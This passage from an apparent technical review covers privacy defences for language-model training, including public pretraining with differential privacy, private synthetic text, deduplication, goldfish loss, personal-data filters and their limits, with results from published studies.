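Everything so far treats the pretraining data as public, so ε doesn't cover it. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) presents public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning as a way to get good models with only modest losses. Public pretraining can make a large difference. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, the best private model without extra data reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report these figures in *Position* and question whether such a model should be called private. Their criticism is partly of their own field, since Tramèr co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues and Kamath co-wrote the one by Yu and colleagues.

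"Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining" describes a hypothetical company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chats with an ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is" and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that it has kept its promise, since the number came from a document that Peter W. had put online years before. Although the scenario is hypothetical, Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorized his number. GPT-2's training data also included a long private chat about politics that somebody had recorded and posted, probably without the participants' knowledge.

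Yu and colleagues had anticipated this objection in a footnote, arguing that the pretrained models are already public, so any loss of privacy has already happened. That is true of the model's weights, which anyone could attack before the company fine-tuned them. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a new product can still do new harm by spreading information to people who would never have looked for it. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers scattered public details about a person and posts them in one place. They also worry that people who feel deceived by such a product will stop trusting DP where it covers all the data, as in a census.

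Tramèr and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for companies to explain which data the guarantee covers, because users already struggle to understand DP when there is only one kind of data. Still, "private with respect to your chats" is a true and useful description, unlike "a private model". A more thorough remedy is to change the pretraining, either by using text that people have agreed to share or by applying DP there too. Li and colleagues also recommended choosing public text more carefully. A developer who fine-tuned VaultGemma privately would have a guarantee for both stages, but the pretraining guarantee would cover only single sequences, and the model would start out much weaker.

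Another criticism is that researchers often pretrain on web data and then test "private" learning on other web data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a popular image test, also occurs in ImageNet, on which many of the models had already trained. OpenAI's image model CLIP scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of the CIFAR-10 training images, which amounts to an ε of 0. Such experiments provide little evidence of how well private training would work on hospital notes or bank correspondence, which may look quite unlike anything on the web.

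The evidence on this point is mixed. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study in which models with public pretraining nearly matched the best non-private results on chest X-rays, but that study did not compare them with models trained privately from scratch. Charles and colleagues removed near-copies of their fine-tuning data from the pretraining text, along with all pages from the same websites, and private fine-tuning still helped. However, their fine-tuning data included Stack Overflow questions, which are still web text like the pretraining data.

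Tramèr and colleagues' last concern is that the best private results need models too large to run on a phone, so users have to send their text to a company's servers to benefit from them. Small models have improved a great deal since 2022, so this is less of a problem for simple tasks.

### Synthetic text as a second route

An organisation can use DP to produce artificial records that resemble the real ones, and release those instead of a model. Developers can then read this text, share it and train any number of ordinary models on it without weakening the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that synthetic text produced without DP is not automatically private, because the model that generates it may copy passages from its training data.

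The most direct method is to fine-tune a language model on the organisation's records with DP-SGD, usually with a label such as a topic or star rating in front of each record. The organisation then generates as many new records with each label as it needs and trains an ordinary model on them. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method for quality when there is enough data and compute. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside customer cannot use this method on a closed commercial model. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) points out that many methods assume the labels are public, although they may be unavailable or sensitive themselves.

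Private evolution avoids training altogether and needs only the ability to send requests to a model.

1. Ask the model for a large set of varied candidate texts, without showing it any private data.
2. Convert the candidates and the private records into embeddings.
3. Let each private record vote for the candidate closest to it.
4. Add noise to the vote counts and keep the candidates with the most votes.
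5. Ask the model for variations on these, and repeat from step 2.

The private records affect the result only through the noisy counts. Apple's system for improving email summaries works on the same principle, with votes from users' phones.

This method also needs many records. Suppose the organisation runs ten rounds with a total ε of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The conversion formula in the census section then gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4 votes on each count in every round. With 10,000 records and 2,000 candidates, the average candidate gets five votes, which is hard to tell from noise. With a million records, it gets 500, so the noise hardly matters.

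*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) argues that the main weakness of private evolution is its limited pool of candidates, rather than the noise. The votes can only select among texts that the model would have written anyway, and if none of these resemble the private records, choosing the closest one won't help much. The paper proposes averaging the private embeddings, adding noise to the averages and having a second model turn them back into text.

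A third method adds noise to the choice of each token while a model paraphrases private text. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) explains that such methods are hard to use for producing large datasets because they may access the private data for every token, so the privacy loss grows with the length of the output.

The most sceptical assessment is *SynBench* (2025), which compares leading methods using generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters and calls private text generation "an unsolved challenge". Quality fell further the less the private data resembled the generator's pretraining text. Some earlier results may have been too favourable because the supposedly private test data had been in the generator's pretraining data. In that case, as Tramèr and colleagues had argued, the stated ε does not describe the real exposure. The benchmark's membership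 tests on the synthetic text detected some signal even at small ε. DP allows a small signal, but if part of it comes from pretraining, adding noise during fine-tuning will not remove that part.

In 2023 Yue and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, tested the fine-tuned generator on public data and Microsoft's customer feedback, and reported that its private synthetic text was competitive with text from a non-private generator. Google improved its keyboard models by first training them on imitation phone messages written by a large public model. No user's text goes into those messages, so they need no DP.

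### Which records it suits

Private fine-tuning works best for sorting text into categories or adopting a style, with data from at least a hundred thousand people. A company that wants to route customer complaints or draft replies in its usual tone has good reason to try it. But the Enron results suggest that a firm with a few thousand employees would lose a lot of model quality if it protected each employee's emails as a whole rather than each email separately.

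The case for clinical text is weaker, although medical records are the standard example in this literature and the X-ray results are encouraging. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and rare conditions that web text covers poorly, and SynBench found the largest losses where such coverage was poor. A single hospital may also have too few patients with a given disease for a private model to learn much about it.

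DP is least suited to tasks that depend on individual records. Many companies connect a chatbot to their documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves relevant passages before the model answers. A private synthetic copy of the documents would be safer to search, but *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) notes that accurate answers need the distinctive details of the originals, which methods that add noise token by token do not preserve. DP is supposed to hide any detail that occurs in only one document. When answers depend on such details, an organisation has to keep the real documents and control who may search them.

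## Removing duplicate text from training data

Deduplication, which removes exact or near copies of text from training data, usually avoids the added expense and loss of accuracy that come with differential privacy (DP). It is a heuristic defence that lowers measured leakage but doesn't prove any limit on it. Developers still have good reason to use it, because most of the text that models repeat from their training data appeared there many times.

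Web text contains many duplicate passages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a 350 GB collection of web pages whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

### How to find the copies

C4 has about 360 million documents, so checking every pair would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using one method to find exact copies of long passages and another to find nearly identical documents.

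The exact method uses a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every ending of a text. For the word "banana", the list is as follows.

| Starting position | Ending |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

Sorting all the endings of a text alphabetically puts repeated strings next to each other. In "banana", the neighbouring endings "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. For a training set, a program joins all documents into one long string, sorts its endings, and reads down the list once to find neighbours that start with the same 50 or more tokens. It then deletes the shared passage from one of the two places. Lee and colleagues checked 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to be safe.

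This method misses pages generated from a template, where a name or date changes every few words. MinHash finds these by comparing the sets of short word sequences that two documents contain. For example, "flights from Canada leave six times a week" and the same sentence with "Norway" in place of "Canada" each contain seven pairs of neighbouring words. They share five of the nine distinct pairs, so their similarity, called the Jaccard index, is 5/9, or 0.56.

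The program estimates this number without comparing whole documents. It applies a hash function, which turns each word sequence into an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest result for each document. The smallest number among all nine word pairs is equally likely to come from any of them. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when it comes from one of the five shared pairs, which happens with probability 5/9. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a short signature for each document.

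Lee and colleagues used five-word sequences and 9,000 hash functions, arranged in 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidates if all 20 minimum hash values matched in at least one group. By their formula, this happens 99.5% of the time at a Jaccard index of 0.8 but about 0.4% of the time at 0.56. The program then compared the candidates directly and discarded the weaker matches.

How much text a developer removes depends heavily on the method. In C4, the exact method flagged 7.2% of the tokens and MinHash flagged 3.0% of the documents. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), another near-duplicate method flagged about 0.7% of documents but wrongly matched long ones. The developers switched to suffix arrays for long documents and found that about 22% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that Bloom filters, which compactly record the text a program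 has already seen, use yet another definition of a duplicate. Readers therefore learn little from the label "deduplicated" unless the developer also gives the method and the threshold.

### The experiments that made it standard

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that were part of a 50-token sequence copied from the training text.

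| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing duplicates reduced copying by a factor of six to fourteen, and the models predicted new text about as well as before. On Wikipedia, removing exact duplicates even lowered perplexity by almost three points. The models got worse only at predicting test passages that had copies in the original training data, which gave the model trained with duplicates an unfair advantage.

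Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how fast the risk grows with the number of copies. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each training passage appeared in it. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one; a proportional increase would have been tenfold. They also tested two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. In a million samples, the model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data, and the model trained on deduplicated data produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

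These experiments let the models write freely. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead used the usual extraction test, in which a model is prompted with part of a training passage and has to continue it exactly. The prompts were up to 450 tokens long. The paper tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of copies of a passage in the training data. For the largest model, it was 33% with 50-token prompts and 65% with 450-token prompts, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized.

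To check that the models were not simply good at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Carlini and colleagues also found that removing exact duplicates from C4 did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies in the original dataset. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, it cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. They suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, so a passage with hundreds of copies is likely to have several left.

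### Inserting personal data on purpose

All this evidence comes from text that happened to be repeated, and such text is often unusual in other ways. Software licences, for example, may be easy to learn as well as common. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by inserting texts into the training data and randomly choosing how many times each appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The texts included book passages, court cases and invented biographies with details such as a birthday and an email address. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

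The table shows the AUC of the best of four standard membership tests on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
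| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the smaller training set, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of it to infer a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

Wei and colleagues recommend two measures in addition to deduplication. The first is to train on a larger dataset, since the same number of copies left a weaker trace among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. This helps less if the larger dataset also contains more copies of the same page, as a larger web crawl may. The second is to put sensitive text early in training. The finished model no longer retained inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, whereas texts that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread throughout. A developer can do this only with text it has already identified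 as sensitive, and might then prefer to leave that text out.

### Reworded copies

Removing only exact duplicates misses copies that differ by a few words. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted artificial 100-token passages, ten times each. They varied how many tokens differed between the copies and ran a membership test on the original passage.

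| What the model saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Changing four tokens kept about 90% of the effect of repetition. If the changes are spread evenly through the passage, the copies no longer share 50 tokens in a row, so the standard exact method does not remove any of the ten. MinHash may also miss them, because it compares whole documents and the passages may be in documents that otherwise differ. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated passages that Shilov and colleagues examined had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. A later version of their work appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that copies with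 10% of their content changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect.

The problem probably grows as models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. The Hubble models are a more important example for privacy. Wei and colleagues trained some of them on reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies, and could still recover personal details. When there were many copies of each biography, an attacker who knew only the name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies than against the one trained on identical copies.

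A person's employer, town and illness may appear on twenty pages that share no long passage, and deduplication would leave all twenty in the training data. A developer who instead removed every page that repeated a known fact would also remove most of what a model needs to learn about the world.

### How much a model can hold

A model has far fewer parameters than training tokens, so it cannot memorize everything. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the limit by training small models on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. Suppose each token is one of 2,048 equally likely values, which takes 11 bits to record. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it with the model's help takes only 1 bit, so the model must have stored the other 10. As the training data grew, the total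 number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter for the small matrices added in LoRA fine-tuning. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter when a model memorizes random labels. The capacity is therefore uncertain by a factor of four or five, but even the highest estimate is small compared with the training data.

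At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that membership inference cannot work reliably on the average training record of most modern models. But models don't spread their capacity evenly. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the same model could store about 870 million of them. Limited capacity makes it unlikely that a model has memorized a typical passage, but doesn't rule out that it has memorized a particular one.

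### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Developers can also change the training itself so that the model never learns a whole passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called goldfish loss. The model still reads the full text, but the loss excludes some tokens, such as one in four, so the model isn't trained to predict them. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each excluded token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

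In the researchers' example, a model that has memorized a passage predicts each token correctly with probability 0.999, so it recites 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If every third token was left out during training and the model guesses each of those correctly with probability 0.95, its chance of reciting the whole passage falls to about 1%.

The program has to leave out the same tokens every time a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn the whole passage. It therefore selects the tokens to leave out by applying a hash function to the preceding tokens, for example the last 13, which gives the same result for every copy of the passage.

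Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none when a quarter of the tokens were left out. In a more realistic run with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, benchmark scores hardly changed, though the model learned more slowly because it trained on fewer tokens. It caught up after training on enough extra text to replace the missing tokens. If a quarter of the tokens are left out, that takes about a third more text.

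Later tests used larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving out 2% of tokens prevented nearly all word-for-word recall in models of up to 8 billion parameters, even after 128 exposures, and that benchmark scores were equal or better. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that, in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, leaving out half the tokens reduced exact copying almost to the level of text the models had not been trained on in the experiment.

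Goldfish loss protects copyright better than privacy, because it breaks up long passages and a secret may be very short. If a phone number takes up four tokens, leaving a random one in four tokens out of the loss still trains the model on the whole number 32% of the time, and leaving out 2% does so 92% of the time. The number may also follow different words on different pages, so different tokens will be left out and the model can learn all of it. Hans and colleagues found that membership inference still worked on models trained with goldfish loss, with only slightly lower accuracy.

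### What deduplication costs

Lee and colleagues searched C4 for near-duplicates using 41.5 kWh of electricity, less than 1% of the 5.86 MWh they estimate for training one model on the original data. Removing the duplicates made the dataset 3.9% smaller and saved about 230 kWh in training, over five times what the search used. Building the suffix array took about 1,000 processor-hours and a machine with enough memory to hold the whole dataset.

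Removing duplicates is harder for datasets of many terabytes. *SEDD* (2025) describes a system that speeds up MinHash by running it on graphics processors. Yang, Aldape and Millidge, at the AI company Zyphra, point out that a developer who keeps adding data must compare each new release with everything already in the collection.

Deduplication can also remove useful information. Lee and colleagues mention that a line crediting an author may recur on many pages, and deleting the repeats leaves the content without its source. Models also need some memorization to answer factual questions without looking anything up, and deduplication may reduce it. Lee and colleagues did not measure either effect.

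### What stays exposed

Deduplication doesn't protect a record that appears only once, because there is no copy to remove. Such a record is usually fairly safe anyway. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that models need a fair number of repetitions before they can recite a passage. But this is an average, and some passages are at more risk than others. When Kandpal and colleagues looked at text that a model had generated, their best membership test recognised 10% of the passages with only one copy in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is a hundred times better than chance. Deduplicated models leak much less often, but an attacker can still recognise many of the leaks, since the same test worked almost as well on the deduplicated model as on the ordinary one (an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.88).

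Removing records can even increase the privacy risk for those that remain. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) tested this on image classifiers by removing the 5,000 training images most vulnerable to membership inference and retraining the models. For the ten remaining images whose risk rose most, excluding any with duplicates, the attack's advantage rose from 0.42 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The removed images had apparently masked a few similar ones. Most other images were not affected, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is in large language models. The effect also applies more directly to deleting whole records than to deleting spare copies, although MinHash does delete whole documents that may differ from the retained copy in a name or an address.

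DP's guarantee holds for every possible dataset, so removing other people's records cannot raise a person's risk above the bound. Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication even for private training, because group privacy weakens the guarantee for repeated text. VaultGemma did reproduce some passages that are common on the web. However, adding one document to a collection can link two clusters of near-duplicates and change which other documents the deduplication program keeps, so the ε calculated for the cleaned dataset doesn't automatically apply to the people in the original one.

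## Filtering personal data before training and copied text after it

Developers can use other heuristic defences besides deduplication. Before training, they can filter out personal details, including those that appear only once, which deduplication misses because it targets repeated text. Afterwards, they can block copied text in the model's output or train the model to refuse requests for personal details.

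### Patterns for numbers, trained detectors for names

The filters that need the least compute look for patterns in the form of a string, such as the characters, @ sign and domain name of an email address. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran improved patterns, with extra rules to reject part numbers and book numbers, on the Pile and checked 1,000 detections by hand. The table gives their estimates and the resulting precision, which is the share of detections that are personal data.

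| Type | Detections | Estimated real ones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| The same with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

A developer who deleted every apparent phone number would also delete about a million other numbers. One of them is 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in software, which starts with a Dallas area code. Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all personal data that a filter finds, because they would have had to read whole documents.

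Given the preceding text, a model with 6.9 billion parameters exactly completed 13.6% of the 483 confirmed items of personal data, including almost 20% of the email addresses. Some of these completions may be guesses, since a person's name and employer often reveal their email address.

Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes a trained detector, usually a small language model that labels each token. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports a test on 100 documents in which pattern matching found 800 of 900 personal items but missed the names of all 100 people listed as references. Three designs with trained detectors found all 900 items but took roughly 70 to 190 times as long per document. They also needed a list of exceptions to avoid removing "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment.

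Running trained detectors on pretraining data has become more feasible since Subramani and colleagues called them infeasibly slow. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight detector released in 2026, uses 50 million parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, it could label the 13 trillion tokens of Gemma 2's training data with about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/250 of the number used to train VaultGemma.

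### How much the detectors miss

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 94% and a recall of 98% on a large artificial benchmark. Recall is much lower when the text doesn't make clear what an item is. The test for this used short examples in which a clue, such as "my home landline number", came before the item, after it or not at all.

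| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Passwords and keys | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All types | 86% | 71% | 58% |

An independent test in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) found a precision of 32% and a recall of 82% on artificial medical consultations, and a precision of 64% and a recall of 49% on English financial documents. The scoring was somewhat strict. Uppala counted a detection only if its start and end were exactly right, and the medical benchmark treats only the questioner's own details as personal, so some detections counted as false alarms were other people's details.

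Uppala also found that the filter almost completely failed on Persian and Ukrainian names, whereas de Bourcy and colleagues report a recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian on artificial examples. Part of the difference may be that Uppala tested names from general text, and the filter is designed to leave public figures' names unchanged. Uppala's test therefore doesn't show how well the filter protects private people in Ukraine.

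Established commercial tools vary widely in how reliably they detect even numbers with a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors on scanned documents. The best found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number and the worst found 70%. The audit recorded eleven types of sensitive information, including seven that none of the detectors could find, and the researchers ended up marking the documents by hand.

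Measured recall also depends on what the benchmark counts as personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) used a language model to relabel two benchmarks according to the paper's own detailed definitions. In one benchmark, 59% to 86% of the positive examples in five categories, such as passport and credit card numbers, were positive only under the original labels. One "passport number" was a string of letters and digits that someone was told not to forget, with no mention of a passport. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of these cases. In the other benchmark, the new labels mostly matched the old ones but added some items, mainly IP addresses inside web addresses.

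Even a filter with 98% recall protects repeated information poorly. If an address appears on 20 pages and the filter misses each copy independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one copy remains. In practice the misses are probably related, because a filter that misses an unusual name on one page is likely to miss it on the others. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that filters are more likely to miss names from groups that rarely appear in the detector's training data.

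### Placeholders and scrubbed text

A developer can delete a document that contains personal data, or scrub it by replacing only the personal items. *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes two common replacements, a label such as "[NAME]" and a different name chosen at random. Using the same substitute for a person throughout keeps the text coherent but lets a reader connect all the details about that person.

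An early study, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023), measured the effects of scrubbing by replacing every detected personal detail in a set of human rights court cases with the same blank and fine-tuning GPT-2 on the result. Perplexity rose from 9 to 16. But the model trained on the original text had a perplexity of 14 once the researchers masked the personal details in its output, so most of the increase came from no longer predicting those details.

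The attack by Lukas and colleagues recovered 23% of the personal details from the ordinary model and none from the scrubbed one. The zero is misleading because they used the same detector to scrub the text and to count leaks, so a name it missed when scrubbing could also be missed when counting. They acknowledge this, and cite a recall of 97% for names but only 80% for care-unit numbers in clinical notes. Membership inference still worked fairly well on the scrubbed model, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.96 on the ordinary model, because most of each case remained in the training data.

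Removing direct identifiers doesn't make a text anonymous. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. A description of someone's appearance can also identify them, and Lukas and colleagues knew of no public tool that could detect such descriptions.

### Personal data in public training sets

According to Subramani and colleagues, the makers of most pretraining datasets have largely ignored personal data, and those who do filter it tend to use pattern matching. Filtering at this scale leaves a lot of personal data behind. Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion web images with captions, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). They found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés.

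CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces, using a detector that found about 91% of faces in their own tests. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed real faces in at least 100 million images. Users can also turn the blurring off. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times, so a later correction would not reach every copy.

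Developers can exclude whole websites instead. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and many owners have done this for AI crawlers since 2023. But CommonPool relies on snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022, and its download program doesn't check a site's current robots.txt. The owner also decides for everyone whose data are on the site. When a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, one of LAION-5B's makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible.

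### Blocking copies and refusing requests

A developer can also check the model's output for copied text. For example, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a short sequence on a list taken from the training data. If so, the model must choose another token. The check needs few computing resources because a compact list of the ten-token sequences that occur more than once in the 800 GB Pile takes up only 1.6 GB. Including sequences that occur only once would take 40.5 GB.

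The filter stopped exact copying of the listed text, but the models still produced slightly altered copies, sometimes even when nobody was trying to get around the filter. When Ippolito and colleagues counted close matches as well as exact ones, measured memorization rose by up to a factor of two, though they caution that their threshold for a close match is imperfect.

Output filters are also better at protecting copyright than privacy. A phone number is much shorter than 150 characters, and a list restricted to repeated sequences leaves out a secret that occurred only once. A filter works only if the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

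The other approach is to train the model to refuse. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023), the company removed personal information from the training data where feasible and trained the model to reject requests that could violate someone's privacy. Refusal training changes how the model responds to ordinary requests, but doesn't necessarily remove what it has memorized. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200. Hong and colleagues note that such extracted text has included personal information.

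Later production models had the same weakness. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and nearly the whole text of some books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. Famous books appear many times on the web, so these results are weak evidence of how often such models would reveal a private person's details. They show that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to stop it from reproducing memorized text.

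### What developers say they do

The leading developers describe filtering in general terms. Google says it used automated techniques to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data" from the training data of its Gemma models. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card (2025) that it filters training data to reduce personal information. It also uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its "privacy-preserving workflows", but it doesn't say in the filter's announcement whether these include preparing training data. OpenAI warns customers that the filter is not an anonymization tool and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

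Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) says that the company's crawler follows robots.txt and doesn't visit pages that require a login, and that the company removes duplicates and filters its data. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) says the company excluded websites likely to contain large amounts of personal information. The Swiss developers of the open Apertus models, who also used goldfish loss, applied sites' current robots.txt rules even to pages collected earlier.

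None of these descriptions gives the share of personal data that remained after filtering, so outsiders can't compare the results. None includes a claim of differential privacy (DP) for a frontier model, and no leading developer appears to have made one since. Google claims DP for VaultGemma, which is far smaller.

### Why a filter can't recognise all private text

A better detector would find more names and numbers, but Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that no filter could find everything private. They rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information violates privacy depends on what kind of information it is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and the terms on which it was shared. A phone number that is public on a company's website can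 be private in a message to a friend.

In their main example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her who will have custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. None of these messages has to contain a number or an address. A filter that removed Alice's message would leave the other two, and it would have to understand what custody implies to recognise Bob's question as private. Sometimes the necessary context isn't in the text, so even a human reader couldn't judge whether the text is private.

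Published text poses the same difficulty, because someone may have posted it to expose another person or meant it only for a few acquaintances. Current language models handle the custody question far better than the detectors of 2022 did, which weakens this part of the argument. But they still can't identify what Alice and Bob agreed to keep between themselves if nobody wrote the agreement down.

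### The same problem with DP's privacy unit

DP protects every record equally, whatever the record says, so a detail that occurs in only one record is protected even if no detector would recognise it. But Brown and colleagues point out that private information can span several privacy units, however the unit is defined.

Suppose Alice messages Bob about her divorce, and Bob later discusses it with Charlie. If the privacy unit is a sentence or a sequence, the news appears in several units. If the unit is everything one person wrote, removing all of Alice's messages still leaves the news in Bob's. If the unit is a conversation, it covers Bob's reply to Alice but not his later conversation with Charlie. Lukas and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between hiding who contributed the data and hiding whom the data are about.

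Under group privacy, the guarantee weakens as more people mention a secret, even though a widely shared secret can still be sensitive. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed in confidence for a year before publishing. If a developer had trained a model on their emails with an ε of only 0.1 per journalist, ε would be 30 for a fact that 300 of them had mentioned. That is no meaningful protection for a source's identity, which may need to stay secret forever.

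DP could in principle treat each secret as a unit, but the developer would then have to find every passage that refers to it, which filters fail to do. *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) proposes a modified guarantee that covers only sensitive attributes and the context that reveals them. This may preserve more accuracy than protecting everything, but it also requires identifying what is sensitive.

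Brown and colleagues accept that DP still works well for information confined to one person's data, such as a search history. Filters and DP tend to fail on different information. If a phone number appears on fifty pages, DP guarantees almost nothing, but a filter can remove most of the copies. DP does protect an unusual confession that appears once and contains nothing a detector would flag. Neither method reliably protects a secret that many people discuss in their own words.

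Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public, and adapt them to private text only on the user's own device. They think consent is not enough, because one person can't consent on another's behalf. They admit that text meant for the public is hard to separate from text that is merely accessible. Pretraining data run to trillions of tokens, so a developer would have to automate that judgement too.

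## Formal and heuristic defences under the same tests

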